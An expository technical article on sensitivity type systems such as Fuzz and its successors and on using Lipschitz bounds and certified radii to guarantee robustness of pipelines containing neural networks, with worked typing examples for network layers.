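# Sensitivity type systems and robustness guarantees for systems built from neural networks

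## Sensitivity, distance and what it means to compose a guarantee

A sensitivity type system is a set of rules for deriving, from a program's text, an upper limit on how far the program's output can move when its input moves a little. Programming-language researchers developed such systems from 2010 onwards to check software that publishes statistics about private data. Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity a Lipschitz constant and use it to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the label a neural network gives it. Both groups need to know how much a whole system can amplify small changes when there is a limit on how much each part amplifies them.

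The question matters for neural networks because many of them amplify small changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. For the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

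A network is also rarely used alone. In a driving system, hand-written code might rescale the camera image before a network labels what is in it, and more hand-written code might then decide whether to brake. In a pipeline like this, each component passes its output to the next, so a small disturbance at the start can grow at every later stage.

### Distance and sensitivity

Any claim about small changes needs a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two values of a type. *A Semantic Account of Metric Preservation* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues) requires that the distance from a value to itself is zero, that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and that the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. It also allows infinite distances, which suit values with no sensible comparison, such as lists of different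 lengths. For two datasets of the same size, a common metric is the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which they differ.

Three metrics are widely used for vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the pixel values of an image. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest absolute difference. These distances can be very different for the same pair of vectors. For example, if every pixel in a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels) is brightened by 0.01, the new image is at L-infinity distance 0.01 from the original, L2 distance 0.28 and L1 distance 7.84.

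The sensitivity of a function f, or its Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function is L-sensitive if

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · distance(x, y) for all inputs x and y.

If the inequality holds for one L, it also holds for every larger L, though the bound is looser. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010), which introduced the language later named Fuzz, gives simple numeric examples. Halving a number and taking its absolute value are 1-sensitive, and doubling is 2-sensitive. Squaring is not L-sensitive for any L, because the gap between the squares of two numbers a fixed distance apart grows without limit as the numbers get further from zero.

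Squaring does have a bound if the inputs stay in a limited range. It is 2-sensitive between −1 and 1, and 10-sensitive between −5 and 5. These are local bounds, which hold only inside a stated region, whereas a global bound holds for all inputs. A local bound is often much smaller and so more useful, but relying on it requires ensuring that the inputs stay in the region.

A function's sensitivity also depends on the metrics used for its inputs and outputs, so a sensitivity stated without them is incomplete. Adding two numbers is 1-sensitive if we measure the distance between input pairs in L1. Under L-infinity it is 2-sensitive, because increasing both numbers by 0.1 moves the pair by only 0.1 but changes the sum by 0.2.

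The main operation in a neural network is multiplication by a matrix of learned weights. Its sensitivity is called the operator norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For L2 distance, the operator norm equals the matrix's largest singular value, which standard numerical software can compute. *Parseval Networks* (2017) gives the corresponding definition for the other metrics. Layers usually add a fixed vector after the multiplication, which doesn't affect sensitivity because it shifts both outputs by the same amount.

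### Chaining functions multiplies their bounds

Suppose f is a-sensitive, and g, which takes the output of f as its input, is b-sensitive. Then for any x and y

distance(g(f(x)), g(f(y))) ≤ b · distance(f(x), f(y))

≤ b · a · distance(x, y).

The first line applies the bound on g to the two values f(x) and f(y), and the second applies the bound on f. The chain is therefore (b · a)-sensitive. Repeating the argument shows that the sensitivity of a chain of any length is at most the product of the bounds of its links, which is called the product bound. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the same proof for L1, L2, L-infinity and the metrics in between.

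A pipeline of three stages that are 2-sensitive, 3-sensitive and 0.5-sensitive is 3-sensitive as a whole, because 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the input changes by 0.1, the change is at most 0.2 after the first stage, 0.6 after the second and 0.3 at the end. This guarantee follows from the three sensitivities alone, so a team can replace the middle stage with another 3-sensitive one and keep it.

The pipeline's true sensitivity may be lower than the product bound. Suppose the values passing through the pipeline are points in a plane. The first stage doubles the horizontal coordinate and the second triples the vertical one, each leaving the other coordinate unchanged, and the last stage halves both. A horizontal change then comes out at its original size and a vertical one at 1.5 times its size, so the pipeline is 1.5-sensitive for L2 distance. The product bound is higher because it allows for the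 case where every stage stretches the same change by its maximum amount, whereas here the first stage stretches horizontal changes most and the second stretches vertical ones most.

Szegedy and colleagues applied this reasoning to deep networks. They treated a network as a chain of layers and computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, but their product is roughly 793,000, before any factor for the normalisation layers. *Parseval Networks* notes more generally that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, though a large one does not show that they exist.

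The bounds for f and g can be multiplied only if the metric on the output of f is the same as the metric on the input of g. Otherwise, the second line of the derivation does not follow from the first. Suppose one stage has a bound on the L-infinity change of its 784 output numbers, and the next has a bound based on the L2 distance between its inputs. An L-infinity change of 0.01 can be an L2 change of 0.28, as with the brightened image, so multiplying the two bounds could understate the total by a factor of 28.

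A broader form of the problem arises in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026), which measures distances between properties of data instead of the data themselves. One example is a malware detector that counts suspicious patterns in a file, where an observer sees only the bracket that contains the count (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on). Such bounds do not compose in general, because the property that matters in one program's output may differ from the property that the next program's bound assumes about its input. The paper's rule for chaining programs therefore explicitly requires the two properties to be compatible under the chosen distance.

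### Why privacy researchers wanted a type system

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. Its basic form requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number the publisher chooses. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues showed in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* that a publisher can meet this requirement by adding random noise to the true answer in proportion to the query's sensitivity divided by ε. A count of patients over 40 has sensitivity 1, since changing one record can change the count by at most 1. A table of patient counts by age band has sensitivity 2, since a changed record can leave one band and enter another. If the programmer underestimates the sensitivity by a factor of c, the noise is too small and the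 guarantee holds only with cε in place of ε. For ε = 1 and c = 5, the permitted factor rises from about 2.7 to about 148, a very weak guarantee.

Such a mistake is hard to see from outside because the answers still look suitably noisy. NIST, the US standards institute, lists incorrect sensitivity calculation among the privacy bugs that are hard to find by testing. The alternative was proof, but Reed and Pierce observed that each new algorithm needed a separate proof. Their type system makes the sensitivity calculation part of ordinary type checking. Every type has a metric, and a function's type includes its sensitivity. A soundness theorem called metric preservation guarantees that a program that type-checks never stretches distances by more than the sensitivity in its type.

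Nothing in that theorem is specific to privacy. Dwork and colleagues describe sensitivity as a Lipschitz condition, with Hamming distance on the databases. Replacing that with L2 distance between images gives the inequality that people studying neural networks want.

### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each possible label and answers with the label that scores highest. Because the answer jumps from one label to another as the input crosses a boundary, no classifier that ever changes its answer has a finite sensitivity in the strict sense, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. The bound applies instead to the scores, which need not jump. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, connects the scores to the answer.

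Let the vector of scores be L-sensitive for L2 distance, and let the margin at some input be m. Change the input by an L2 distance r. The score vector then moves by at most L · r. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the top score and raise a rival by equal amounts, and since squares add up under L2 distance, each of the two can move by at most L · r/√2. The gap between them shrinks by at most twice that, which is √2 · L · r. Hence

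new gap ≥ m − √2 · L · r,

and the top label keeps its place as long as r is smaller than m / (√2 · L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result. For the certificates in their experiments they used a variant, which bounds the network up to its last layer and then works directly with that layer's weights. The distance m / (√2 · L) is a certified radius: no change of the input within it can change the classifier's answer.

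Suppose the three-stage pipeline above ends in a vector of scores, so that L = 3, and the margin for some image is 1.2. The certified radius is 1.2 / (√2 × 3), or about 0.28. For an image of 784 pixels, this just covers a change of 0.01 in every pixel at once, or 0.28 in a single pixel. Other metrics change only the constant; in the general formula given by Brau and colleagues, √2 becomes 2 for L-infinity distance and 1 for L1.

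The margin means little without L, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the sensitivity by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. A loose L directly reduces the certified radius. With the pipeline's true sensitivity of 1.5 in place of the product bound of 3, the same image would have a certified radius of about 0.57. A local bound often helps, but the radius then can't extend beyond the region where the bound holds. Tsuzuku and colleagues distinguish three reasons the certified radius can be smaller than the smallest change that fools the network: the computed bound may exceed the true global sensitivity, the global sensitivity may exceed the local one, and even the exact local sensitivity may give too small a radius.

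The radius certifies that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for every image within the radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least a stated size.

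### Where the bound comes from

All of this assumes that L is known, but for a trained network someone has to establish it. Researchers have four main ways to obtain a bound, three for changes to the network's input and one for changes to its training data. The first is to build the network from layers whose bounds are fixed in advance. The second is to train the network normally and then analyse it as a whole, which can give a smaller bound than multiplying the layers' bounds. The third, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. The fourth is to apply a sensitivity type system to the training procedure. This limits how much the trained network can change when the training data change, so it does not supply L.

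Three points are in dispute. The first is how to handle components with no finite bound, such as the standard attention layer of language models, which Brau and colleagues show to be unbounded. The second is how far the bounds exceed measured behaviour, and whether bounds that loose are still useful. The third is whether a bound composed on paper holds for running code, since the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) reports that essentially every library for differential privacy had underestimated the sensitivity of basic sums because computer arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic.

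## How a sensitivity type system derives a bound from a program

Multiplying bounds by hand is easy for three stages but harder for real programs, which also reuse values, branch, loop and pass functions to other functions, and every edit means redoing the calculation. Reed and Pierce had the type checker do this work. A type checker is the part of a compiler that checks, before a program runs, that it never does something like add a number to a piece of text. In their language, Fuzz, it also checks that the program's output can't change too much when the input changes a little.

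The main advantage is that checking is automatic. Any program that passes the check has a formal proof of its bound, and standard tools can compile and run it. The method also covers higher-order programs, in which functions take other functions as arguments. An earlier privacy system, McSherry's PINQ, offered a fixed set of database operations and a few ways to combine them. In Fuzz, a programmer can write those combinations as ordinary functions, and the checker works out their bounds.

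The checker needs only each component's signature, which is its type and sensitivity. A neural network can therefore be part of a typed program if some other method supplies a bound for it. But a wrong signature invalidates every bound that depends on it. For example, Fuzz has a built-in function that adds up a quantity over all the records in a set. Its signature gives a sensitivity of 1, which is correct only because the implementation first clips each record's contribution to between −1 and 1, and the checker does not verify this clipping.

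### Every type has a distance

In Fuzz, each way of building a type comes with a rule for measuring distance.

| Type | Values | Distance between two values |
|---|---|---|
| R | real numbers | absolute difference |
| !r A | the values of A | r times their distance in A |
| A ⊗ B | pairs | sum of the distances between the components |
| A & B | pairs | the larger of the distances between the components |
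| A + B | a value of A or a value of B, with a tag for which | the distance in A or B if the tags match, otherwise infinite |
| A ⊸ B | 1-sensitive functions from A to B | largest distance between their outputs on the same input |

The distance between two lists of numbers is the sum of the distances between corresponding elements (the L1 distance) if the lists have the same length, and infinite otherwise. Sets are a separate built-in type, and the distance between two sets is the number of elements that belong to only one of them. Adding one patient to a database represented as a set therefore produces a database at distance 1 from the original.

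The scaling operator !r lets a single kind of function type express every sensitivity. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, doubling puts the outputs 0.2 apart, so doubling is not 1-sensitive on R. In the type !2 R, the same inputs count as 0.2 apart, so doubling is a 1-sensitive function from !2 R to R. In general, a function from A to B is r-sensitive exactly when it belongs to !r A ⊸ B. Fuzz also has the ordinary function type A → B, which puts no bound on how far apart the outputs can be and is equivalent to !∞ A ⊸ B.

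The type of the built-in filter, (row → bool) → db ⊸ db, uses both kinds of function. Filter takes a test on records and a database, and keeps the records that pass. The test can be any function, such as "is this patient over 40?", and filtering is still 1-sensitive in the database, because adding one record to the input adds at most one to the output.

### Contexts and the basic rules

An expression usually depends on several variables, so the checker keeps a context, which lists each variable with its type and a sensitivity. The statement

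x :₂ R, y :₀.₅ R ⊢ e : R

means that e is a real-valued expression that is 2-sensitive in x and 0.5-sensitive in y. If x moves by 0.1 and y by 0.4, then e moves by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Let Γ and Δ be contexts. Γ + Δ adds their sensitivities variable by variable, counting a missing variable as 0, and rΓ multiplies every sensitivity in Γ by r. Most of a derivation uses three rules, given here in the compact form from *Sensitivity Analysis using Type-Based Constraints* (D'Antoni, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2013). The original Fuzz rules give the same bounds in smaller steps.

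Variable: Γ, x :ᵣ A ⊢ x : A, provided r ≥ 1.

Function: if Γ, x :ᵣ A ⊢ e : B, then Γ ⊢ λx. e : !r A ⊸ B.

In the typing rule for function application, if Γ ⊢ f : !r A ⊸ B and Δ ⊢ e : A, then Γ + rΔ ⊢ f e : B. The contexts Γ and Δ record how sensitive f and e are to each variable, and r bounds how much the function can magnify a change in its argument. The rule therefore multiplies the sensitivities in Δ by r and adds them to those in Γ to bound the sensitivity of f e to each variable.

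Under the variable rule, any sensitivity of 1 or more is a valid bound for x, because an expression consisting only of x changes exactly as much as x does. The context can also contain variables that the expression ignores.

The function rule applies to λx. e, the function that takes x and returns e. If e is r-sensitive in x, the function is r-sensitive. The other variables in e stay in the context because the function itself changes when they change.

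The application rule gives the product bound. If e is 2-sensitive in x and f is 3-sensitive, then f e is 6-sensitive in x. The Γ in the result accounts for any variables f itself depends on, such as an adjustable setting.

The application rule adds contexts, so when a variable is used twice, the sensitivities of the two uses add. Addition is 1-sensitive in each argument, so each occurrence of x in x + x contributes 1 and the total is 2. This is correct because x + x doubles x. Reed and Pierce took the idea from linear logic, in which an assumption is a resource that a proof uses up.

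They apply this counting to k-means, an algorithm that groups data points into clusters by repeatedly improving a guess at the clusters' centres. Each round of their private version computes three noisy quantities per cluster: the sum of the x-coordinates, the sum of the y-coordinates, and the number of points. The round uses the data three times, so the data have type !3 in its signature, and the privacy loss is at most 3ε per round, or 6ε for two rounds. With 6ε set to 0.05 and 12,500 synthetic points, the program usually found centres reasonably close to the true ones.

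However, the counting ignores the direction in which each use of a variable changes the result. Subtraction is also 1-sensitive in each argument, so x − x gets a sensitivity of 2 although its value is always 0.

### A program typed line by line

Suppose g is a component with signature !3 R ⊸ R, such as a small neural network that estimates speed from a sensor reading. The program below combines two readings, x and y.

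| Line | Sensitivity in x | Sensitivity in y |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 · x | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| b = a + y | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c = g(b) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| d = 0.5 · x | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| result = c − d | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The whole program has type !6.5 R ⊸ !3 R ⊸ R, so it takes x, then y, and returns a number. If x changes by 0.1 and y by 0.2, the result changes by at most 6.5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.25.

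If g simply triples its input, the result is 3(2x + y) − 0.5x = 5.5x + 3y, so the true sensitivity in x is 5.5. The checker can't derive this smaller bound because it uses only g's signature, which also fits a function that multiplies its input by −3. With that function, the result is −6.5x − 3y, so 6.5 is the smallest bound that holds for every g with this signature.

### Pairs and branches

The two pair types need different rules because they measure distance differently.

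The distance between two pairs of type A ⊗ B is the sum of the distances between their components. If Γ ⊢ e₁ : A and Δ ⊢ e₂ : B, then Γ + Δ ⊢ (e₁, e₂) : A ⊗ B, where Γ + Δ adds the sensitivities that Γ and Δ assign to each variable.

Maximum distance: if Γ ⊢ e₁ : A and Γ ⊢ e₂ : B, then Γ ⊢ ⟨e₁, e₂⟩ : A & B.

The pair (x, x) is thus 2-sensitive in x under ⊗ and 1-sensitive under &. For pairs of numbers, ⊗ gives the L1 distance and & gives the L-infinity distance. Neither gives the Euclidean distance that work on neural networks often uses.

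The smaller bound for & is valid only because a program can extract just one component of an & pair at a time, whereas it can use both components of a ⊗ pair together. Without this restriction, a program could put two copies of x into an & pair with a sensitivity of 1, extract both and add them, and the type system would wrongly assign x + x a sensitivity of 1.

Reed and Pierce give an example with sets. The union of {b} and {c, d} is {b, c, d}, and the union of {a} and {c, d, e} is {a, c, d, e}. The first inputs, {b} and {a}, are at distance 2, the second inputs are at distance 1, and the outputs are at distance 3. This distance is no more than the sum of the input distances but exceeds their maximum, so union is 1-sensitive on ⊗ pairs but not on & pairs.

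Programs branch by examining a value of a sum type A + B and running different code depending on its tag. The rule is:

The rule for case expressions is that if Γ ⊢ e : A + B, and Δ, x :ᵣ A ⊢ e₁ : C, and Δ, y :ᵣ B ⊢ e₂ : C, then Δ + rΓ ⊢ (case e of x. e₁ | y. e₂) : C.

Both branches share the context Δ, so each variable needs a sensitivity large enough for either branch. The rule does not add the two branches' sensitivities together, because only one branch runs. The bound also covers two runs that take different branches. The values they branch on have different tags and are therefore infinitely far apart, so the bound for that pair of runs is already infinite.

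The Boolean type is a sum type, so true and false are infinitely far apart, and a test such as x > 0 has no finite sensitivity. An if-statement that depends on such a test therefore has no finite bound in x, even if its two branches give almost the same result near 0.

Programmers can sometimes avoid the test. Sorting a list of numbers is 1-sensitive, but the usual sorting programs compare numbers and so fail to type-check with a finite bound. Reed and Pierce add a built-in operation that takes two numbers and returns them in order. It is 1-sensitive because the two numbers are equal at the point where it starts to swap them, so its output doesn't jump. This lets them type insertion sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, and the faster bitonic sort. In 2010 they left open whether standard fast algorithms such as merge sort could be typed.

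Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues later revised how the rule handles zero and infinity. A branch that returns 0 for true and 100 for false ignores any data attached to the tag, so r could be 0. If 0 · ∞ were 0, as in the original paper, the rule would then make the program 0-sensitive in the tag, although changing the tag moves the output by 100. The original rules avoid this error by allowing only positive r. The revised rules allow r to be 0 but set 0 · ∞ to ∞, so that values with different tags remain infinitely far apart after scaling.

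### Why the bounds are correct

Metric preservation is the theorem that justifies these rules. Suppose an expression e type-checks in a context that gives the variables x₁ to xₙ sensitivities r₁ to rₙ. Run e twice, with the two values of each xᵢ at distance dᵢ. If the first run returns v, the second returns some v′, and

distance(v, v′) ≤ r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ.

The proof is by induction. For each typing rule, the inequality for the whole expression follows from the inequality for its parts. For a variable, the output moves by d, which is at most r · d because r ≥ 1. For a ⊗ pair, the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their components, so the bounds for the components add, just as the contexts do.

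Application takes more work, because both the function and its argument can differ between the two runs. Suppose the first run applies f to v and the second applies f′ to v′. By the triangle inequality,

distance(f(v), f′(v′)) ≤ distance(f(v), f(v′)) + distance(f(v′), f′(v′)).

The first term on the right is at most r times the distance between v and v′, because f is r-sensitive. This accounts for rΔ in the rule. The second term compares two functions on the same input, so it is at most the distance between f and f′, which accounts for Γ.

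This argument uses the fact that f is r-sensitive, but a simple induction assumes only that f and f′ give nearby outputs on the same input. Reed and Pierce report that their first attempt at the proof fails at this point. They fix it with a stronger induction hypothesis, which also limits the number of execution steps to handle recursion. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues have a shorter proof for the part of the language without recursion. They interpret each type as a set with a metric and let the function type contain only 1-sensitive functions, so the sensitivity of f is available from the start.

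### Letting a solver find the numbers

Writing a sensitivity on every function is tedious, and a small change in one place can force changes in many others. D'Antoni and colleagues automate the task in two stages. The first stage resembles ordinary type checking, but it introduces a variable for each unknown sensitivity and records the inequalities that the rules require. The second passes those inequalities to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical and numerical constraints. Any solution gives valid bounds, and a further search looks for the smallest.

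One of their examples is

(λf. 2 + f x) (λy. 3 · y + 0.5 · x).

The first function receives the second as f and applies it to x. The variable x affects the result both as the argument of f, which is 3-sensitive, and inside the body of the second function, where it is multiplied by 0.5. The application rule requires j ≥ r₁ + i · r₂, where j is the whole expression's sensitivity in x, r₁ is the first function's sensitivity in x, i is its sensitivity in f, and r₂ is the second function's sensitivity in x. The smallest values of r₁, i and r₂ are 3, 1 and 0.5, so the smallest j is 3.5. The expression simplifies to 2 + 3.5x, so the bound is exact in this case.

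Because i and r₂ can both be unknown, the inequalities can contain products of unknowns, which many solvers handle badly. Z3 nevertheless solved the constraints for each of five programs from the privacy literature in under 200 milliseconds, and in under a second it found a good approximation to the smallest bound that the typing rules allow. The solver would still return 2 for x − x, because the rules allow no smaller bound.

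### What recursion does to the bounds

A recursive function calls itself, and the checker usually can't determine how many times. The Fuzz rule for recursion therefore multiplies by infinity the sensitivity of every variable that the function captures from its surroundings.

A recursive function can still have a finite bound for its own argument. For example, map, which applies a function to each element of a list, is recursive and has type (A ⊸ B) → list A ⊸ list B. It uses each list element exactly once, so it turns a 1-sensitive function on elements into a 1-sensitive function on lists.

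Other recursive functions do worse. Consider scale, an example from Arquez, Toro and Tanter (2025) in *Gradual Sensitivity Typing*, which multiplies v by a whole number n through repeated addition:

scale 0 v = 0

scale n v = v + scale (n − 1) v

The second line uses v once directly and once through the recursive call, so if scale has sensitivity s in v, then s ≥ 1 + s. Only infinity satisfies this, even though scale 10 is multiplication by 10, which has sensitivity 10.

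Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues found a finite bound for recursive functions whose body is r-sensitive in the recursive call, with r < 1. A change in a captured variable has its full effect at the first level of recursion, r times that at the second, r² times at the third, and so on. These effects add up to 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so the rule multiplies the sensitivities of captured variables by 1/(1 − r) instead of infinity. This factor is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1. The rule suits data in which later items matter less, such as a list whose distances shrink by a factor of r with each position. It doesn't help with scale, whose body is 1-sensitive in the recursive call.

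Recursion also affects the theorem, because a recursive program may run forever. Suppose a programmer filters a database with a test that never finishes on one record. The program hangs if the database contains that record and returns an answer otherwise. Two databases that differ only in that record are at distance 1, but there is no second output to compare.

Reed and Pierce discuss three remedies. The language could put a time limit on each test and leave out any record whose test exceeds it. The checker could require a proof that the test always finishes, which would need a more complex analysis. Or the theorem could apply only when both runs finish, which they consider much less desirable for privacy, since an observer could learn about a record by seeing the program hang. The weaker theorem would also be a poor robustness guarantee, because a tiny disturbance could freeze the system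 without violating it.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues prove the stronger result for Fuzz itself, without such built-in set operations. They treat running forever as an outcome at infinite distance from every ordinary value, so if the typing gives a finite bound on the distance between two runs, either both finish or neither does.

### Bounds that depend on sizes

The type of scale in Fuzz is so uninformative because a Fuzz sensitivity has to be a fixed number, and the right answer here depends on n. Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues (2013) addressed this in *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* with DFuzz, an extension of Fuzz whose types can mention sizes. In DFuzz, scale has the type

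∀i. N[i] → !i R ⊸ R,

where N[i] is the type whose only value is the whole number i. The type gives a sensitivity of i in v for every i. In the same way, a function that adds noise i times, at a cost of ε each time, can have a total cost of i · ε in its type. A trained network with a fixed number of layers can do without this, but a procedure whose number of steps is a setting cannot.

The extra precision makes checking much harder, because the sensitivities are now polynomials in the size variables and the checker has to decide whether one polynomial is at least as large as another for all whole numbers. Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015) proved in *Really Natural Linear Indexed Type Checking* that no algorithm can do this for every DFuzz program. Their proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation P = 0 has a whole-number solution,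 and which no algorithm can solve in general. The equation has no solution exactly when P² ≥ 1 for all whole numbers. Moving the negative terms of P² to the other side gives an inequality between two polynomials that are both valid DFuzz sensitivities. A programmer can write a function whose smallest sensitivity is one of these polynomials and declare the other as its bound. A checker that was always right would therefore decide whether P = 0 has a solution.

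The same paper gives a practical workaround, an algorithm that starts from the smallest parts of the program and computes the least sensitivity each part needs. Two branches might need r and r², and neither is larger for every r, so the paper adds a "maximum" operation to the language of sensitivities. The checker then treats sizes as if they could be any non-negative real number, since an algorithm can always decide whether the resulting inequalities hold over those numbers. An inequality that holds for all such reals also holds for all whole numbers, so the checker never accepts a wrong bound. It does reject some correct bounds, such as those that rely on i² ≥ i, which holds for every whole number but fails at i = 0.5. Almost all of the original DFuzz examples still pass.

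### Later designs

Fuzz handles privacy with the same machinery as sensitivity. It has a type for random results, and the distance between two of them is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities they give to any outcome, divided by ε. With this metric, a 1-sensitive function from databases to random results is exactly an ε-differentially private one. Basic differential privacy is therefore itself a sensitivity property, as *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (2018) also notes. A widely used relaxation adds a second number, δ, which is roughly a small probability that the guarantee fails. This version doesn't fit a system that scales a single distance by a single factor.

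Duet, which Near, Darais and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with this by splitting the language in two. One half tracks sensitivity with rules like those of Fuzz, and the other adds up privacy loss in ε and δ. Operations that add noise connect the halves. Duet can type private training algorithms for machine learning, but the split restricts how programs can use functions that take private data as input.

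*Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* (Toro and colleagues, 2023) presents Jazz, which supports the same kinds of privacy with fewer restrictions on higher-order programs. Jazz also changes when the use of a variable counts toward a program's sensitivity. In Fuzz, a program that builds the pair ⟨x, y⟩ and extracts only x counts as 1-sensitive in y, because the pair has one context for both components. In Jazz, the type of the pair records what each component depends on, and only the dependencies of the extracted component count.

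Abuah, Darais and Near designed Solo (2022) to be easier to adopt than earlier systems. Fuzz, Duet and Jazz rely on linear types, which count the uses of each variable, and few mainstream languages fully support them. Solo instead labels each value with a list of its sensitivities to named data sources. An existing type checker can handle these lists, so programmers can use Solo as a Haskell library.

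GSoul, a language by Arquez and colleagues, moves some sensitivity checks to run time. A programmer can write a question mark for an unknown sensitivity, or an interval such as 1 to 3. The type checker accepts any use that might be valid, and the program checks the rest as it runs. Suppose a function requires an argument that is at most 10-sensitive in x. Both scale(10, x) and scale(11, x) pass the type checker, but the second stops with an error when it runs. Each value carries a record of how the program computed it, because equal values can have different sensitivities. If x is 1, then x + 1 and x + x both equal 2, but the first is 1-sensitive in x and the second is 2-sensitive.

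Intervals let the type checker decide some cases that would otherwise need a run-time check. For example, if a list contains x scaled by 1, 2 and 3, a purely static system has to give every element the worst bound, 3, so it rejects a call that passes the first element to a function requiring a sensitivity of at most 1. If the programmer declares the interval 1 to 3, GSoul accepts the call and checks it at run time. Its type checker still rejects a call that requires a sensitivity of 0, and it accepts a call that allows 3 without a run-time check.

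Errors at run time raise the same difficulty as programs that never finish. One run might stop with an error while a run on a nearby input succeeds, and an observer can then learn something about the input from the error. When a GSoul program contains question marks, metric preservation holds only for pairs of runs that both return results. Arquez and colleagues prove that the stronger theorem still holds if the sensitivities in the program's final type have finite upper limits and the inputs are a finite distance apart. Then either both runs return results within the bound or both fail, even if question marks remain inside the program.

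## Typing the layers of a neural network

A trained network is a program built from a few kinds of operation, so the typing rules apply once each operation has a signature, which depends on the metric. In this table, L and M are the sensitivities of the components f and g.

| Layer | Sensitivity for L2 | Sensitivity for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a matrix W | largest singular value of W | largest row sum of absolute weights |
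| Adding a bias (a fixed vector) | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 | 1 |
| Average pooling, separate windows of k numbers | 1/√k | 1 |
| Convolution | largest singular value of its full matrix | largest row sum of its full matrix |
| Residual block, x + f(x) | 1 + L | 1 + L |
| Sum of two branches, f(x) + g(x) | L + M | L + M |
| Two branches joined end to end | √(L² + M²) | the larger of L and M |

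ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which never moves two numbers further apart. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives sensitivities of 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax, where earlier papers had used 1, which is valid but loose. GELU, a smoothed ReLU used in GPT-style language models, has a sensitivity of about 1.13, so giving it a signature of 1 would make the product bound for a network with 24 GELU layers too small by a factor of about 19.

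Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each window of an image. That number can't change by more than the largest change to any entry in the window, so the sensitivity is 1 if the windows don't overlap. If they do, one pixel can affect several outputs. With 3 by 3 windows placed every two pixels, a pixel can belong to four windows, and the L2 sensitivity rises to √4 = 2.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by a large matrix that repeats the kernel's weights, and the signature has to use the norm of that matrix. Suppose each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs. The kernel (1, 1) has an L2 norm of 1.41, but raising 1,000 inputs by 0.1 each raises every output by 0.2, so the sensitivity is close to 2.

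A residual block adds its input x to the output of its inner layers, f(x). If f has sensitivity L, the block has sensitivity 1 + L, because it uses x once directly and once through f. Sensitivities also add when branches share an input and the network sums their outputs. If the network instead joins the outputs into one longer vector, the combined sensitivity depends on the metric. For example, two branches with sensitivities 3 and 4 give 7 under L1, 5 under L2 and 4 under L-infinity.

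Luo extends these rules to any network without loops. The bound multiplies the sensitivities along each path from input to output, then adds the products for all the paths. Luo also gives a version that cuts the network at points every path crosses and multiplies the bounds of the pieces. This mainly saves computation, since ten residual blocks in a row have 1,024 paths but need only ten factors. Luo describes this version as significantly tighter, but expanding the product gives the same sum over paths, so the bound improves only if another method supplies a smaller bound for some piece.

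The standard attention layer has no finite signature, and some normalization layers have one only on restricted inputs.

### A residual network typed line by line

Consider a residual block with two weight matrices, W₁ with L2 operator norm 1.5 and W₂ with norm 0.8, and biases u and v.

| Line | Sensitivity in x |
|---|---|
| a = W₁ · x + u | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| b = ReLU(a) | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| c = W₂ · b + v | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
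| result = x + c | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 |

If x is an image of 784 pixels, the block has type !2.2 R⁷⁸⁴ ⊸ R⁷⁸⁴, where R⁷⁸⁴ is the type of vectors of 784 numbers with L2 distance.

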